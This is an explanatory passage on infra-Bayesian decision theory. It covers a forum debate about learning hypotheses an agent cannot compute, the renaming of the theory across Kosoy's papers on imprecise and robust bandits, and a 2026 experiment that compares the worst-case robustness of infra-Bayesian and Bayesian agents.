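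Gelb's order is probably better for most readers. The 2020 sequence extended both Bayesian probability and reinforcement learning theory, but many people on LessWrong knew only Bayesian probability. Gelb teaches reinforcement learning theory before changing it. One reader called Gelb's opening post the best explanation they had seen, but nobody seems to have tested whether Gelb's readers can use infra-Bayesianism better than earlier readers could.

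### Learning what you can't compute

A commenter on Gelb's opening post challenged the argument that an agent can't learn about a world more complex than itself. Their example uses networks of points, some joined by lines. A *clique* is a group of points that are all joined to each other, and an *independent set* is a group in which no two points are joined. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding the largest of either in a big network.

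Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either its largest clique or its largest independent set. A learner can find out which with one question, by asking about a network of ten points that are all joined to each other. The answer will be 10 for cliques and 1 for independent sets. The learner still can't calculate the function's value for most large networks. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole collection of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

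The reply granted this but called it "mostly immaterial". Outside contrived examples, a learner can rarely handle a collection of hypotheses that it can't evaluate. It is also extremely implausible that anyone could find a collection that is practical to write down and feasible to learn from, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

This defends the theory's motivation well, but it rests on a judgement about plausibility, whereas Gelb had called it impossible for an agent to specify a hypothesis more complex than itself. The clique example is also less damaging than it looks, because a learner that knows the answer is "cliques" still can't predict the value for a large new network, so it may not be able to act on what it has learned.

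### "Imprecise", "robust" and "ambiguous"

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), is about a standard machine-learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In Kosoy's version, each option has a credal set instead of a single distribution. She explained on LessWrong that she had used "imprecise" in the title because the results hold for every hypothesis and need no prior, so they weren't Bayesian in any meaningful sense. The theory's original name would therefore have been inaccurate for these results as well as unfamiliar. A leading machine-learning journal published a version in July 2025 with the added subtitle "Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game".

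The LessWrong announcement of Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper was titled "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but the paper itself is called "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making", and neither its abstract nor its introduction mentions infra-Bayesianism. Instead of Omega, Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict its own movements fairly well but not those of the people around it, a self-driving car among unpredictable drivers, and an investment program whose rivals learn from its trades.

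They also compare their results with earlier ones in machine learning. For one known problem, the best previous bound on regret grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and theirs grows as √T. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. A specialist can see the value of this without accepting any criticism of Bayesianism. But their algorithm wasn't computationally efficient, so the improvement was theoretical.

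Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) uses a third term, "ambiguous", for a setting where a learner may predict several labels at once and the hypotheses may allow several too. Then, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) used "robust bandits" for what the thesis had called "imprecise bandits". They present a reasonably fast algorithm for a special case and show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard. They credit Levi and Walley and describe their setting as a generalisation of ordinary bandits using imprecise probability. They changed the mathematical comparison but still open with AI alignment, their reason for wanting the result.

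Someone who searches for only one of these names will miss some of the work. That may not matter much in the long run, since Bayesian networks spread under several names at once.

### Slot machines with traps

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of outside use so far, and it kept the original name. It presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for small problems with finitely many outcomes. The 15 authors collaborated through a research mentoring programme, and a reinforcement-learning workshop accepted the paper. Given a single distribution, the agent matched a Bayesian agent's results exactly, as it should if infra-Bayesianism generalises Bayesianism.

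Their main test has two slot machines, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better machine sometimes costs the player 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats both kinds of world as possible without giving either a probability. These are the results for the Bayesian agents that always chose the machine that currently looked best:

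| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times the median regret. The worry about pessimism was therefore partly justified, at least for an agent that never assigns the danger a probability.

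In another test, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second because its worst case is better. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of these chances, but acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread the probability evenly would also choose the second. Woodhouse would have objected to this comparison because it uses a weak version of Bayesianism.

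By late 2026 most of the published work still came from Kosoy, Appel and their collaborators, with little sign of adoption outside AI alignment. The change of vocabulary may have helped the papers reach machine-learning specialists, but the papers also contained results that the 2020 sequence lacked. In 2021 Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had regret bounds only for toy settings, and by 2025 a journal reviewer had much more to assess.
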